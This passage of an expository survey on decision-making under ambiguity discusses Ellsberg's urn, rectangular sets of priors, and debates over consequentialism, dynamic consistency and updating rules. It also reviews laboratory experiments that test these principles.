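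Let p be 3/4. After an unfavourable result, the worst prior is the one under which the effect is −3 or 3, and the expected effect is −3/2. After a favourable result, the worst prior is the one under which the effect is −1 or 1, and the expected effect is 1/2. The two results are equally likely, so the value of approval under the hull is −1/2, and the official now strictly prefers to reject. No prior in the original set is the worst after both results. In general, the value of approval under the hull is −(2p − 1), so it falls as the study becomes more accurate, even for an official who will approve whatever the study finds.

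Lim's theorem covers sets whose priors all give the data the same probabilities. The hull preserves the ranking of actions exactly when averaging the updated sets, weighted by the probabilities of the results, gives back the original set. He calls this condition *Aumann plausibility*. It holds only if the person has a single probability distribution over everything the data could help to settle, which here is the effect in the studied population. For each possible value of that effect, they have a set of distributions over what the data cannot settle, and they may combine any choice from one set with any choice from another. Requiring a zero average breaks this structure, because a prior that is more optimistic about one case has to be more pessimistic about the other. Without that requirement, the hull does not change the official's ranking.

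Lim concludes that statisticians should choose after seeing the data only if their priors have this structure. With such priors, more informative data never makes them worse off, just as with a single prior. The probability of "not yellow" varies across the urn's priors, so the theorem does not cover that news. It does cover news about whether the ball is black, because all the priors give black probability 1/3. Given "not black", the probability of red ranges from 3/8 to 5/8. Averaging the sets updated on "black" and "not black", with weights 1/3 and 2/3, gives back C.

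Lim also warns that statisticians often call a set rectangular without saying in what order the information arrives. A set that combines priors over a parameter with a fixed model of the data is rectangular for someone who learns the parameter first, but a statistician sees the data first. Using a result by Andrew Ellis, Lim notes that if all data are possible under every parameter value, a set can be rectangular for both orders only if it contains a single prior.

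### Players who learn different things

In a game, several people may need rectangular beliefs about the same opponent while expecting to learn different things. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, construct a game in which this is impossible. They begin with two players. Player 1 chooses L, R or O. Player 2 moves only after L or R, without knowing which, and chooses M or N. Player 2's payoffs are:

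| Player 1's choice | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 101 |
| R | 101 | 100 |
| O | −1 | −1 |

Suppose player 2 is nearly sure of R, and considers every belief that puts a weight of 9/10 on R and distributes the other 1/10 in any way. Before the game, the worst case is that all of this 1/10 goes to O. M is then worth 90.8 and N is worth 89.9, so player 2 plans to play M. If their turn comes, they know that player 1 did not choose O, and the worst case for M becomes a 1/10 chance of L. M is now worth 90.9 and N is worth 100. (Player 2 can do slightly better than N by playing M with probability 1/102, which hedges between L and R.)

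Replacing player 2's beliefs with their hull fixes this. In the hull, O can have a probability of up to 1/10 and, separately, L can have a probability of up to 1/10 given that player 2 moves. M is then worth about 81.7 in advance and N is still worth 89.9, so player 2 no longer plans to play M.

Aryal and Stauber then add a player 3, who moves after either O or R followed by N, without knowing which. They require players 2 and 3 to hold the same set of beliefs about player 1, and player 3 to treat the choices of players 1 and 2 as independent. Player 3 is also unsure how likely player 2 is to play N. For player 2 to be consistent, the shared set must be rectangular with respect to learning whether player 1 chose O.

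Player 3 is consistent only if a single belief maximizes both the probability that player 3 moves and the probability that O is the reason, given that player 3 moves. The first is highest when O and the sequence R, N are both as likely as the beliefs allow, but the second is highest when R, N is as unlikely as possible. No single belief does both, so player 3's set of beliefs is not rectangular, and for some payoffs player 3 will abandon a plan.

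When each player has a single prior, planning before the game and choosing at each move lead to the same behaviour. This equivalence is the main practical use of Kuhn's theorem. Aryal and Stauber conclude that, under MEU, an economist who wants to keep it must either let players 2 and 3 disagree about player 1 or study only games in which the conflict does not arise. Otherwise, the economist has to analyse the game move by move and assume consistent planning in Strotz's sense.

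## Should outcomes that can no longer occur affect a choice?

Enlarging the set of priors makes the urn decision maker consistent, but they no longer make Ellsberg's choices. Suppose instead that they keep the original set C, which allows 30 to 50 red balls, and know that someone will tell them whether the ball is yellow. What they should do is disputed, and the answer depends on four premises.

1. *Ellsberg's choices are rational.* It is reasonable to prefer black if both bets pay 0 on yellow and red if both pay 1.
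2. *Reduction.* A plan is exactly as good as the act it amounts to.
3. *Consequentialism.* Once the person knows that the ball is not yellow, what yellow would have paid makes no difference to the choice.
4. *Dynamic consistency*, here in the sense of keeping to a chosen plan. A rational person does after the news what they planned before it.

The urn decision maker cannot satisfy all four. The first two lead them to choose a different plan in each problem. But the third makes them rank the colours the same way in both problems after the news, so they break the fourth unless they happen to be indifferent.

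### The case against Ellsberg's choices

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein reject the first premise. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), they say that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Someone who gives up consequentialism, they argue, will let irrelevant sunk costs affect their choices, and someone who gives up dynamic consistency will be averse to information.

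A sunk cost is money that a person has spent and cannot recover, and the usual advice is to ignore it. The urn shows how someone who keeps to a plan can be charged with failing to do so. Suppose both bets pay 0 on yellow, and someone sells a separate ticket that pays 1 if the ball is yellow. Without the ticket, the best plan is to bet on black, worth 1/3. With the ticket, which costs 1/4, the best plan is to bet on red, worth 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, so the decision maker buys it. If they then hear that the ball is not yellow and keep to their plan, they bet on red. A neighbour with the same priors, who had no chance to buy a ticket, bets on black. Both know the same facts and face the same two bets, but the first also holds a ticket that is now worthless.

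The second charge applies to a person who ignores the ticket, such as the full Bayesian updater. When yellow pays 1, this updater would give up as much as 1/12 to avoid the news, because they know it will make them switch from red to black. With a prize of $120, they would pay up to $10 to avoid hearing a true statement about the ball. Someone with a single prior would never do this, because they could listen to the announcement and still do what they would have done without it.

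The amount a decision maker would pay to avoid the news depends on what yellow pays. If yellow pays t, with t between 1/2 and 1, a full Bayesian updater would pay up to t/6 − 1/12. Below 1/2 they would pay nothing, because they plan to bet on black and still choose black after the news. Someone who uses maximum likelihood updating always bets on red after the news, so they would pay up to 1/12 to avoid it when yellow pays nothing. If a full Bayesian updater can toss a coin to choose between the bets, they would do so after the news, since the toss is worth 1/2 to them. The news then costs them 1/24 both when yellow pays 1 and when it pays nothing. Without the coin, it costs them 1/12 in the first case and nothing in the second.

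Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to updating rules like Hanany and Klibanoff's. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new belief depends on the old belief and the news. Under these rules, it also depends on the person's plan and the options they turned down. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the sets of priors in these models are not beliefs as economists normally use the word.

Inconsistency can cost someone money if they consider only the current choice. Suppose a full Bayesian updater of this kind holds the bet on black, with yellow also paying 1. A trader offers to swap it for the bet on red, with yellow still paying 1, for a fee of 1/24. They accept because the swap raises the value of their position from 7/12 to 5/8 after the fee. If the ball is not yellow, the trader offers to swap red back for black for another 1/100. They accept again because they now value black 1/63 more than red.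 Whatever the colour of the ball, they receive what the original bet would have paid, less at least 1/24.

In 2015, the philosopher Ray Briggs made a parallel argument about people who violate the sure-thing principle even though they know all the probabilities. In a sequence of choices, such a person can follow a strategy that leaves them worse off in every state than another available strategy.

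Rejecting the first premise means holding that most of the people who make Ellsberg's choices are mistaken. Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the mistake to a misapplied habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so it is sensible to be wary, and subjects carry this wariness over to an urn that nobody has rigged. This explanation is plausible for quick answers in an experiment, but less so for Savage and the others who, as Ellsberg reported, stood by such choices on reflection.

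### Risks already borne

Machina rejects the third premise because he holds that a risk someone has borne still matters to them if their preferences are not separable across events. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, such a person therefore derives their later preferences from their earlier ones by conditioning on any risk they have borne, so their later choices always match their plans.

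The sunk-cost objection does not quite fit this behaviour. The price of the yellow ticket lowered every payoff by 1/4, and MEU preferences do not change when all payoffs fall by the same amount. If the decision maker had paid 1/4 and received nothing for it, they would bet on black before and after the news, like their neighbour. Their choice depends on a payoff that protected the bet on red while yellow was still possible, not on the money they spent. In a 2009 comment on Al-Najjar and Weinstein's paper, Siniscalchi shared some of their misgivings about dropping consequentialism but rejected the sunk-cost argument as they had put it.

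But the objection can be restated without the money. The ticket made a bet on red attractive because the two together paid on 80 balls, however many of them were red. Once the ball is known not to be yellow, that protection is gone, and it is hard to say why having had it is a reason to bet on red now.

Other cases support Machina's view better. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, the philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an example due to the economist Peter Diamond, which Machina had also discussed. Someone must give a single good to either Robbie or Bobbie, who are equally deserving, and tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one. Suppose Bobbie wins the toss. If a toss was better than giving Bobbie the good outright, why not toss again? Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would give Robbie an overall chance of 3/4 and Bobbie only 1/4, which would undo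 the fairness of the first. The chance that Robbie had and lost is therefore a reason to give Bobbie the good now. Bradley and Stefánsson find no comparable benefit in the urn case, where a person who bets on red because of what yellow would have paid is refusing to take account of a change in what they know.

Machina's position also leaves open how much of the past should count. If a lapsed ticket on yellow matters, in principle so does a bet the person lost ten years ago, and an observer would need to know all such bets to predict the next choice.

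### Planning around one's own later choices

Siniscalchi's 2011 paper gives up the fourth premise and relies on consistent planning, Strotz's idea of choosing the best plan among those one will follow. In the earlier example, a full Bayesian updater accepts a payment of 1/2 on either black or red when yellow pays 1, because they know they would otherwise bet on black. They reject the same offer when yellow pays 0. In both cases they rule out the plan "bet, then choose red", which they would not carry out, and then compare the remaining plans by their values before the draw.

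| | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet, then choose black | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Bet, then choose red (struck out) | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Take the payment | 7/24 | 5/8 |
| Consistent planner's decision | Bet, then choose black | Take the payment |

A person who did not look ahead would decline the payment when yellow pays 1, intending to choose red, and would then choose black. The consistent planner also refuses the trader's first swap, because they know they would pay to reverse it.

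If a person is indifferent at the later choice, consistent planning breaks the tie using the earlier preference. For example, under Cheng's relative maximum likelihood updating with weight 1/10, black and red are equally good after "not yellow", so someone offered only those two bets can carry out both of Ellsberg's plans. Siniscalchi treats ties in a separate axiom because building the tie-breaking rule into his main axiom would bring back a version of P2 and rule out Ellsberg's choices.

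Economists had often described consistent planning as a game between a person's successive selves, partly because nobody can observe what someone believes about their own future choices. Siniscalchi instead starts from the person's ranking of whole decision trees before the draw. When yellow pays 1, the urn decision maker would rather commit to red than to black. But they are indifferent between committing to black and being free to choose later, because they expect to choose black. An observer can therefore work out the later preference from choices made before any news arrives.

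Under the same ranking, the urn decision maker would pay at most 2/3 − 7/12 = 1/12 for a contract binding them to red, and the same amount at most to avoid the announcement. If they already had the contract, they would pay nothing to avoid the announcement. They are averse to the information because they value commitment, and staying uninformed is one way to get it.

Since information also has its uses, the balance can go either way. Take one of Siniscalchi's examples, recast as a guess between two boxes. One box contains a prize worth 1, and a note names one of the boxes. The person's set contains two priors and their averages:

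| Note names | Prize is in | Prior 1 | Prior 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 8/10 | 0 |
| A | B | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| B | A | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| B | B | 0 | 8/10 |

Under every prior, the note has an 8/10 chance of being right. Without the note, either box is worth only 1/10, because under one of the priors the prize has a 9/10 chance of being in the other box. Reading the note and opening the box it names would be worth 8/10. But for a full Bayesian updater who reads "A", the chance that the prize is in A ranges from 0 to 8/9, and the chance that it is in B ranges from 1/9 to 1, so they open B. They do the reverse after reading "B". In advance, reading the note is therefore worth 2/10 to them. That is 1/10 more than not reading it, so they still want the information, but being able to commit to following the note would be worth a further 6/10.

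Consistent planning keeps people from being exploited, but it cannot make their later choices sensible. Someone who always opens the box that a mostly accurate note does not name is hard to call rational, even if they foresee doing so. The updating rule causes this behavior. A maximum likelihood updater follows the note, and under Cheng's rule any weight above 1/64 on the likeliest priors is enough for a person to follow it. Consistent planning is compatible with any of these rules, but whichever one people use, they must accept that they will sometimes pay to restrict themselves, and so end up with less in every state than if they had kept to their first plan.

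### News that makes a known chance unknown

Bradley and Stefánsson keep consequentialism in the urn and reject reduction. They trace Ellsberg's choices to the way people value chances. In their account, half a chance of a prize can be worth more than half the prize, and someone who values chances in this way will prefer a known chance to one that might be high or low. Under the priors in C, the chances of winning are as follows:

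| Plan | Before the draw | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black, yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 4/9 to 4/7 |
| Red, yellow pays 0 | 1/4 to 5/12 | 3/7 to 5/9 |
| Black, yellow pays 1 | 7/12 to 3/4 | 4/9 to 4/7 |
| Red, yellow pays 1 | 2/3 | 3/7 to 5/9 |

When yellow pays 1, betting on red is attractive because it gives a known 2/3 chance of winning. The announcement removes that known chance, so a person who cares about known chances has a reason to reconsider. A sophisticated person takes this into account from the beginning. A bet on "red or yellow" with no announcement to come pays the same in every state as a plan to bet on red after an announcement, but the person will know different things when they choose. Ellsberg's choices concern the first situation and need not carry over to the second. Hill reaches a similar conclusion by letting the set of priors depend on the news a person expects.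 A drawback of this view is that an act can become better or worse merely because somebody has scheduled an announcement.

Bradley and Stefánsson also say that the charge of information aversion begs the question. The coin that decides between a bet on red and a bet on yellow illustrates their argument. The plan is worth 1/3, and either bet alone is worth 1/4. Someone who learns how the coin landed before placing a bet, and has no other coin to toss, is left with a bet on a single colour, so they would pay up to 1/12 to avoid learning the result. The result carries no information about the urn, so they give up no chance to bet more accurately by avoiding it. If it is reasonable to be cautious about unknown chances, it is reasonable to want the hedge, and so to avoid news that would remove it. Siniscalchi makes the same point and thinks "information aversion" is a misleading name, since the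 person does not object to information as such.

This reply works less well for the announcement about yellow, as Bradley and Stefánsson note. Learning that the ball is not yellow bears on the chances of black and red, so a person who pays to avoid the announcement turns down evidence about the bet.

### What would make Ellsberg's choices rational

The arguments so far concern whether Ellsberg's choices can be maintained when news arrives. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, thinks that neither side has explained why the choices would be rational. He grants Al-Najjar and Weinstein that dynamic choice is awkward under ambiguity, but adds that their argument could be reversed. If aversion to ambiguity is rational, then the awkwardness may be real, and people may have to get used to it. Economists' ideas about belief and updating come from probability theory, so they can hardly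 settle whether departing from it is reasonable.

In his view, the defenders do no better, because dropping the sure-thing principle permits Ellsberg's choices without giving a reason for them. Their model cannot distinguish someone who has thought carefully about thin evidence from someone who just dislikes one source of risk more than another, or who has muddled their probabilities. The MEU formula does not help, because a theorem that represents choices by a set of priors redescribes the choices without explaining them.

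Nehring himself questions an assumption behind the four premises, that the person can rank every pair of acts. He starts from the ranking on which all the priors agree. It leaves black and red unranked, and updating every prior never makes it inconsistent. The person must still choose, and Nehring proposes that they look for the choice with the most even support from all the priors, which he calls *robust*.

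One rule of this kind, which he developed in earlier work, scores each act under each extreme prior. The score is 0 if the act does as badly as the worst undominated option under that prior and 1 if it does as well as the best. The person chooses the act whose lowest score is highest. In the urn, black scores 1 and red scores 0 under the prior with 30 red balls, and the scores are reversed under the prior with 50. Tossing a fair coin to choose between red and black scores 1/2 under both priors, so the person tosses the coin.

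The payoff on yellow does not affect these scores, because under each prior it adds the same amount to every option. The news does not affect them either, since Bayes' rule scales all the differences between the options by the same factor. The person therefore tosses the coin whatever yellow pays, both before and after hearing "not yellow". Outcomes that can no longer occur do not affect the choice, and the person carries out every plan, but does not make Ellsberg's choices. On this account, we should give up the first premise after all, for a reason unrelated to sunk costs or unwelcome news.

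Robust choice has its own drawback, because the best option depends on what else is available. Nehring illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager. A secular life has utility −10 if there is a god and 0 if there is none. A religious life has utility 9 if the person picks the right god, −11 if they pick the wrong one and −1 if there is none. If there is only one faith and the chance that God exists is somewhere between 0 and 10 percent, which life is better depends on the prior, and the rule above leads to a coin toss. Now suppose there are 40 rival faiths and the person has no reason to prefer one to another. Picking one at random gives −10.5 on average if one of the gods exists and −1 if none does. The secular life is better in both cases, so the person now chooses it instead of tossing a coin.

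Economists normally consider such reversals irrational, because the merits of an option should not depend on which other options are available. Nehring replies that robustness is a measure of how well the priors support choosing an option from a particular set, not a merit of the option itself, so it can change when the set does.

Nehring then asks what happens if a person insists on one fixed ranking of all acts and fills the gaps with an aversion to ambiguity. Given his other axioms, the result is MEU with a set that contains every prior the person considers reasonable, which he calls a "semi-rational" response to ambiguity. He does not allow the set to shrink towards a neutral middle, as in the model of Gajdos and colleagues. He denies that any middle is neutral, because the middle changes when one describes the states differently. By this standard, the urn's C is defensible only if the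 decision maker actually considers fewer than 30 or more than 50 red balls unreasonable. Otherwise they should use the whole range from 0 to 80.

Nehring does not claim that people choose robustly. He concedes that the calculations would be daunting and that few people have the detachment the attitude requires.

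## What experiments show about contingent reasoning and dynamic consistency

Nehring was not trying to describe how people actually choose, but several groups of experimenters have studied this using urns and bags much like the 120-ball urn. The colours vary between experiments, so below, black is always the colour with a known number, red is the uncertain colour compared with it, and yellow is the other uncertain colour.

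### Do people want the hedge, or do they miss the argument?

People who make Ellsberg's usual choices may value the protection that a payoff on yellow gives to a bet on red. Or they may never have asked themselves which colour they would pick if the ball were not yellow, the only case in which their choice matters. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations.

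The urn held 90 balls, 30 of them black, and a winning bet paid $10. One group saw the two choices in the usual form. For another group, the experimenters put the choices in a contingent form: they told subjects what they would receive if the ball was yellow, whatever they chose, and asked them to pick black or red for the case in which it was not. These subjects committed to a choice before learning anything about the ball, so each answer amounted to the same act as in the usual form. Someone who wants the hedge and sees that the act is the same should answer both forms the same way.

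In the usual form, 57.7 percent of subjects violated P2, and 50.9 percent did so in Ellsberg's direction. In the contingent form, 27.8 percent violated it, about half as many. Much of the change came from the choice in which yellow paid $10, where the share choosing black rose from 25.4 to 52.4 percent.

The contingent form points out that the payoff on yellow is the same for both bets, and it asks the subject to suppose that the ball is not yellow. To separate the two effects, Esponda and Vespa gave 71 more subjects only the first part, and 43.7 percent of them violated P2. This was not significantly lower than the 57.7 percent with neither part, but it was significantly higher than the 27.8 percent with both. Esponda and Vespa conclude that people's main difficulty is putting themselves in a situation that has not happened. The urn problem is only weak evidence for this, since explaining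 the payoffs alone accounts for almost half of the total drop.

The pattern is clearer in an election problem that they ran alongside it. An urn holds seven white and three coloured balls, and the subject and two computers vote on the colour of a ball drawn from it. If the ball is white, both computers vote "white"; if it is coloured, they split their votes. The subject earns $5 if the majority is right. The subject's vote matters only when the ball is coloured, so "coloured" is never the worse vote. Yet 84.8 percent voted "white". Explaining the payoffs reduced this to 77.5 percent, and asking subjects to vote supposing that the computers had split reduced it to 46 percent. A preference for hedging can't justify voting "white", so the contingent form must have corrected a mistake. This makes it more plausible that the contingent form also corrects some mistakes in the urn problem.

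But it does not correct all P2 violations. In Allais's gambles, the violation rate was 19.1 percent in the usual form and 28.6 percent in the contingent one, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a separate experiment, 131 subjects answered both forms. In the urn problem, 72.5 percent changed at least one of their two answers between forms. The contingent form brought 36.6 percent into line with P2 but moved 13 percent the other way. The 13 percent are hard to explain if the contingent form only helps people see an argument they had missed.

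Maxmin expected utility could also explain the switch to black, because a full Bayesian updater makes the same switch on learning that the ball is not yellow. A subject who answered the contingent question as if they had really learned this could therefore change their answer without any error in reasoning about the colours. But treating two descriptions of one act differently would still violate reduction. Esponda and Vespa acknowledge that some people may prefer to keep the whole picture in mind. They find this less plausible than difficulty reasoning from a supposition, because the contingent form still lets subjects consider the whole picture, and many no longer do. However, they do not regard the question as settled.

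### Which requirement people give up after the news

If reduction holds, people who make Ellsberg's choices cannot satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. In the experiments below, dynamic consistency means making the same choice after receiving information as before. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, tested which one people violate.

The urn held 30 balls, 10 of them black, and each correct bet paid €4. Ninety subjects in Mannheim answered four questions. The first two were Ellsberg's choices, and the other two asked subjects to make the same choices if they learned that the drawn ball was not yellow. Subjects also rated how strongly they liked each choice. The experimenters dropped six who gave a rating of zero, since they were probably indifferent, and classified the other 84 as follows.

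| | Ambiguity averse | Ambiguity neutral | Ambiguity loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied both requirements | not possible | 21 | not possible |
| Only consequentialism | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| Only dynamic consistency | 6 | not possible | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Of the 52 subjects who were not ambiguity neutral, 79 percent satisfied consequentialism and 12 percent satisfied dynamic consistency. Random answers would have given 50 and 25 percent, because two of the four possible pairs of answers after the news satisfy consequentialism and only one matches the earlier choices. Another 11 subjects had looked like expected utility maximisers in the first two questions but broke at least one requirement in the last two.

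The way the experimenters settled the bets weakens this result. Each question had its own draw, and for the last two the experimenters kept drawing until the ball was not yellow, as the instructions had announced. Nobody could win anything on yellow in those questions, so no subject had borne a risk on yellow, and Machina's argument about risks already borne does not apply.

In Esponda and Vespa's contingent form, subjects received the payoff on yellow if a yellow ball came up, so this problem does not arise. Even so, 72.2 percent gave the same answer whether yellow paid $10 or nothing, so the tendency to ignore that payoff does not depend on the redrawing.

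In both experiments, people only imagined the news. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, gave 157 subjects in Rotterdam real information. They first classified subjects by their answers to Ellsberg's choices, using a bag of 100 cards, 33 of them black. A second bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportions. Half the cards of each colour had odd numbers and half had even numbers. Subjects chose which colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and which, possibly the same, if it was even. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again. A win paid €10.

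Subjects could use the numbers to hedge. If M red cards have odd numbers, then 67 − M yellow cards have even numbers, so a bet on red if odd and yellow if even wins on exactly 67 cards, whatever M is. A bet on black in both cases wins on only 66. Once the subject learns that the number is odd, the hedge is gone, because red now wins on M of the 100 odd cards and black on 33, as in the first bag. An ambiguity-averse subject who satisfies dynamic consistency stays with red, while one who satisfies consequentialism switches to black.

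Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47 percent violated dynamic consistency and 26 percent violated consequentialism. Among the 66 ambiguity-neutral subjects, both rates were 21 percent. The gap between the two rates was wider among the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who had used the hedge, of whom 17 switched to black after the news and four kept their colour.

Many subjects missed the hedge. Forty-three chose black for both odd and even, giving up one winning card in 200, an expected loss of five cents. They look dynamically consistent if they choose black again after the news. Excluding them lowers the share of ambiguity-averse subjects who satisfied dynamic consistency to 17.6 percent. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that these subjects used a shortcut, because it is easier to see that black has known odds than to work out the hedge.

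The test of consequentialism compares the choice after the news with the choice from the first bag, which a different person had filled. It therefore also assumes that subjects trusted both people equally. A subject who trusted one more than the other could fail the test without caring about outcomes that could no longer occur.

The news "odd" also differs from news about yellow. Half of the cards are odd whatever M is, so subjects who hear "odd" learn nothing about the bag. The news only removes a hedge, like the result of the coin toss that Bradley and Stefánsson thought it reasonable to avoid hearing. These subjects could not avoid the news, and most of those who had hedged gave up their plan.

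Subjects did not know that they would choose twice, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have planned for their own change of mind. Georgalos (2021), in *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, addresses this by fitting models of dynamic choice to experimental data and sorting people into three types. *Resolute* people carry out their original plan, as Machina recommends. *Naive* people make a plan without foreseeing that they will abandon it. *Sophisticated* people are Siniscalchi's consistent planners. Georgalos rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects. Among those who were not neutral towards ambiguity, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute.

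This agrees with the two experiments above that resolute choice is rare, and adds that many people seem to expect their own reversals. But the classification is less direct than a count of reversals, because a sophisticated person may never visibly abandon a plan. The evidence for their type is how well a model of foresight fits their choices.

### Which updating rule people use

Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects in the Mannheim experiment satisfied consequentialism, meaning that they ignored what yellow would have paid. After "not yellow", they should bet on black under full Bayesian updating and on red under maximum likelihood updating. Of the 35 who satisfied consequentialism, 29 bet on black and six on red. Cohen, Gilboa, Jaffray and Schmeidler had found similar results in an earlier experiment with hypothetical payments.

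These choices are weaker evidence about the updating rules than they seem. The experimenters kept drawing until they got a ball that was not yellow, so every prior gave that outcome probability one. A maximum likelihood updater who understood the procedure would therefore have kept all the priors and also bet on black.

Even without the redrawing, a bet on black would be consistent with updating rules other than full Bayesian updating. Under Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule, for example, someone whose initial priors cover every possible number of red balls bets on black if the weight on the maximum-likelihood priors is below 1/4.

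*Learning from Unknown Information Sources* (Liang 2025) reports a finer test, a laboratory experiment in which subjects received news from a source whose accuracy might be either high or low. Subjects responded less than they would to a source of medium accuracy, which is the benchmark, especially when the news was good. Stock prices also reacted less to earnings forecasts from analysts with no track record, and the gap was larger for good news.

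Cheng uses the laboratory data to estimate where people fall between the two extreme rules. As an example, suppose a bet pays 1 if a company is sound, which has a known chance of 2/3. A report is right either 9/10 or 1/2 of the time, and the average of these is 7/10. The chance that the company is sound is then:

| | Accuracy 9/10 | Accuracy 7/10 | Accuracy 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After good news | 18/19 | 14/17 | 2/3 |
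| After bad news | 2/11 | 6/13 | 2/3 |

A full Bayesian updater with MEU preferences values the bet at the lowest figure in each row, which is 2/3 after good news and 2/11 after bad news. A maximum likelihood updater uses the accuracy that made the news more likely. Since the company is probably sound, good news is more likely from the accurate source and bad news from the inaccurate one, so this updater values the bet at 18/19 after good news and 2/3 after bad news. A weight of 1/2 between the two rules gives exactly the values for medium accuracy, 14/17 and 6/13.

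When the initial chance was above one half, Liang's subjects valued bets below the medium-accuracy benchmark after good news and above it after bad news. In Cheng's terms, they used a weight below 1/2 for good news and above 1/2 for bad news. Neither extreme rule nor any rule with one fixed weight can describe them. This is why Cheng's theorem allows the weight to depend on the event.

Liang's explanation is that people are insensitive to the accuracy of uncertain sources and also dislike the uncertainty. Insensitivity alone would keep the value of the bet close to 2/3 after either kind of news, even if no one discarded priors. But the cases where the initial chance is one half or less support Cheng's account. In those cases, MEU predicts a value below the benchmark for every weight, after both good and bad news, and the data match this prediction in all but one of them.

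### Testing all the axioms at once

The experiments so far test one or two axioms with a handful of choices. Dembo and colleagues instead test whole theories, using data from a 2014 study by Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv in which each subject made 50 budget choices among three securities. If a subject's choices do not fit a theory, one can shrink the budgets until they do. The score is the largest fraction of their original size at which the choices fit. A score of 0.9 means that the person wasted up to a tenth of their money by the standard of that theory.

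Only 20 of the 154 subjects made choices that fit some utility function exactly, and nobody's choices fit expected utility exactly. In a comparison group, 168 subjects faced the same task but knew all three probabilities. The two groups' distributions of expected utility scores were statistically indistinguishable, so by this measure, not knowing the probabilities did not make people detectably less consistent with expected utility.

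Ellsberg could still be right about how people choose. Under uncertainty, 28.6 percent of subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility, but 68.2 percent did so for a broad class of models that allow several priors. A broader class always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues ran the same comparison on simulated subjects who chose at random but matched the real ones in how well a single even prior fitted them. Allowing several priors improved the fit more for the real subjects. Their departures from a single prior were therefore partly systematic, and resembled hedging more than noise. When the probabilities were known, non-expected-utility models fitted most people only slightly better than expected utility did, because most of expected utility's shortfall came from choices that those models cannot explain either.

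These data cannot show whether people keep to a plan, because participants received no new information. They also cannot show what a person would choose if asked to suppose that one of the securities had not paid.

### Where the results meet and where they clash

Three of the experiments measure nearly the same two things by different methods.

| | Esponda and Vespa | Dominiak and colleagues | Bleichrodt and colleagues |
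|---|---|---|---|
| Made Ellsberg's usual choices | 50.9% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| Satisfied consequentialism, or its counterpart in the contingent form | 72.2% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The second row is stable, even though the news was a supposition in the first two experiments and a real announcement in the third. The first row varies. Bleichrodt and colleagues made the ambiguity-averse choice slightly worse on average, and a cost of five cents may have deterred mildly averse people. How subjects are paid also matters. Dembo and colleagues cite evidence that paying subjects for one randomly selected choice can roughly halve measured ambiguity aversion, because the random selection works as a hedge. The proportion of people who violate P2 therefore depends partly on the design of the experiment.

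The sharpest disagreement is over why people violate the sure-thing principle. Esponda and Vespa attribute much of the violation to how people picture the problem, while the budget data suggest a preference that stays consistent over 50 decisions. Both explanations may be right. The budget task shows all three payoffs together, which makes the opportunity to hedge easy to see, whereas the contingent form draws attention away from it. Someone could hedge systematically whenever they see the whole act and still pick black when asked to suppose that the ball is not yellow. None of these experiments gave the same people both tasks.

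Such an experiment would not settle the dispute over rationality. Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects who received news violated dynamic consistency, so consequentialism is the better assumption for predicting behaviour. That does not make consequentialism the better principle, just as 84.8 percent voting "white" did not make it a good vote. The contingent form is not a neutral test either. A defender of P2 can say that it gets people to consider the only case that matters, while a defender of Ellsberg's choices can say that it hides the payoff that made betting on red safe.
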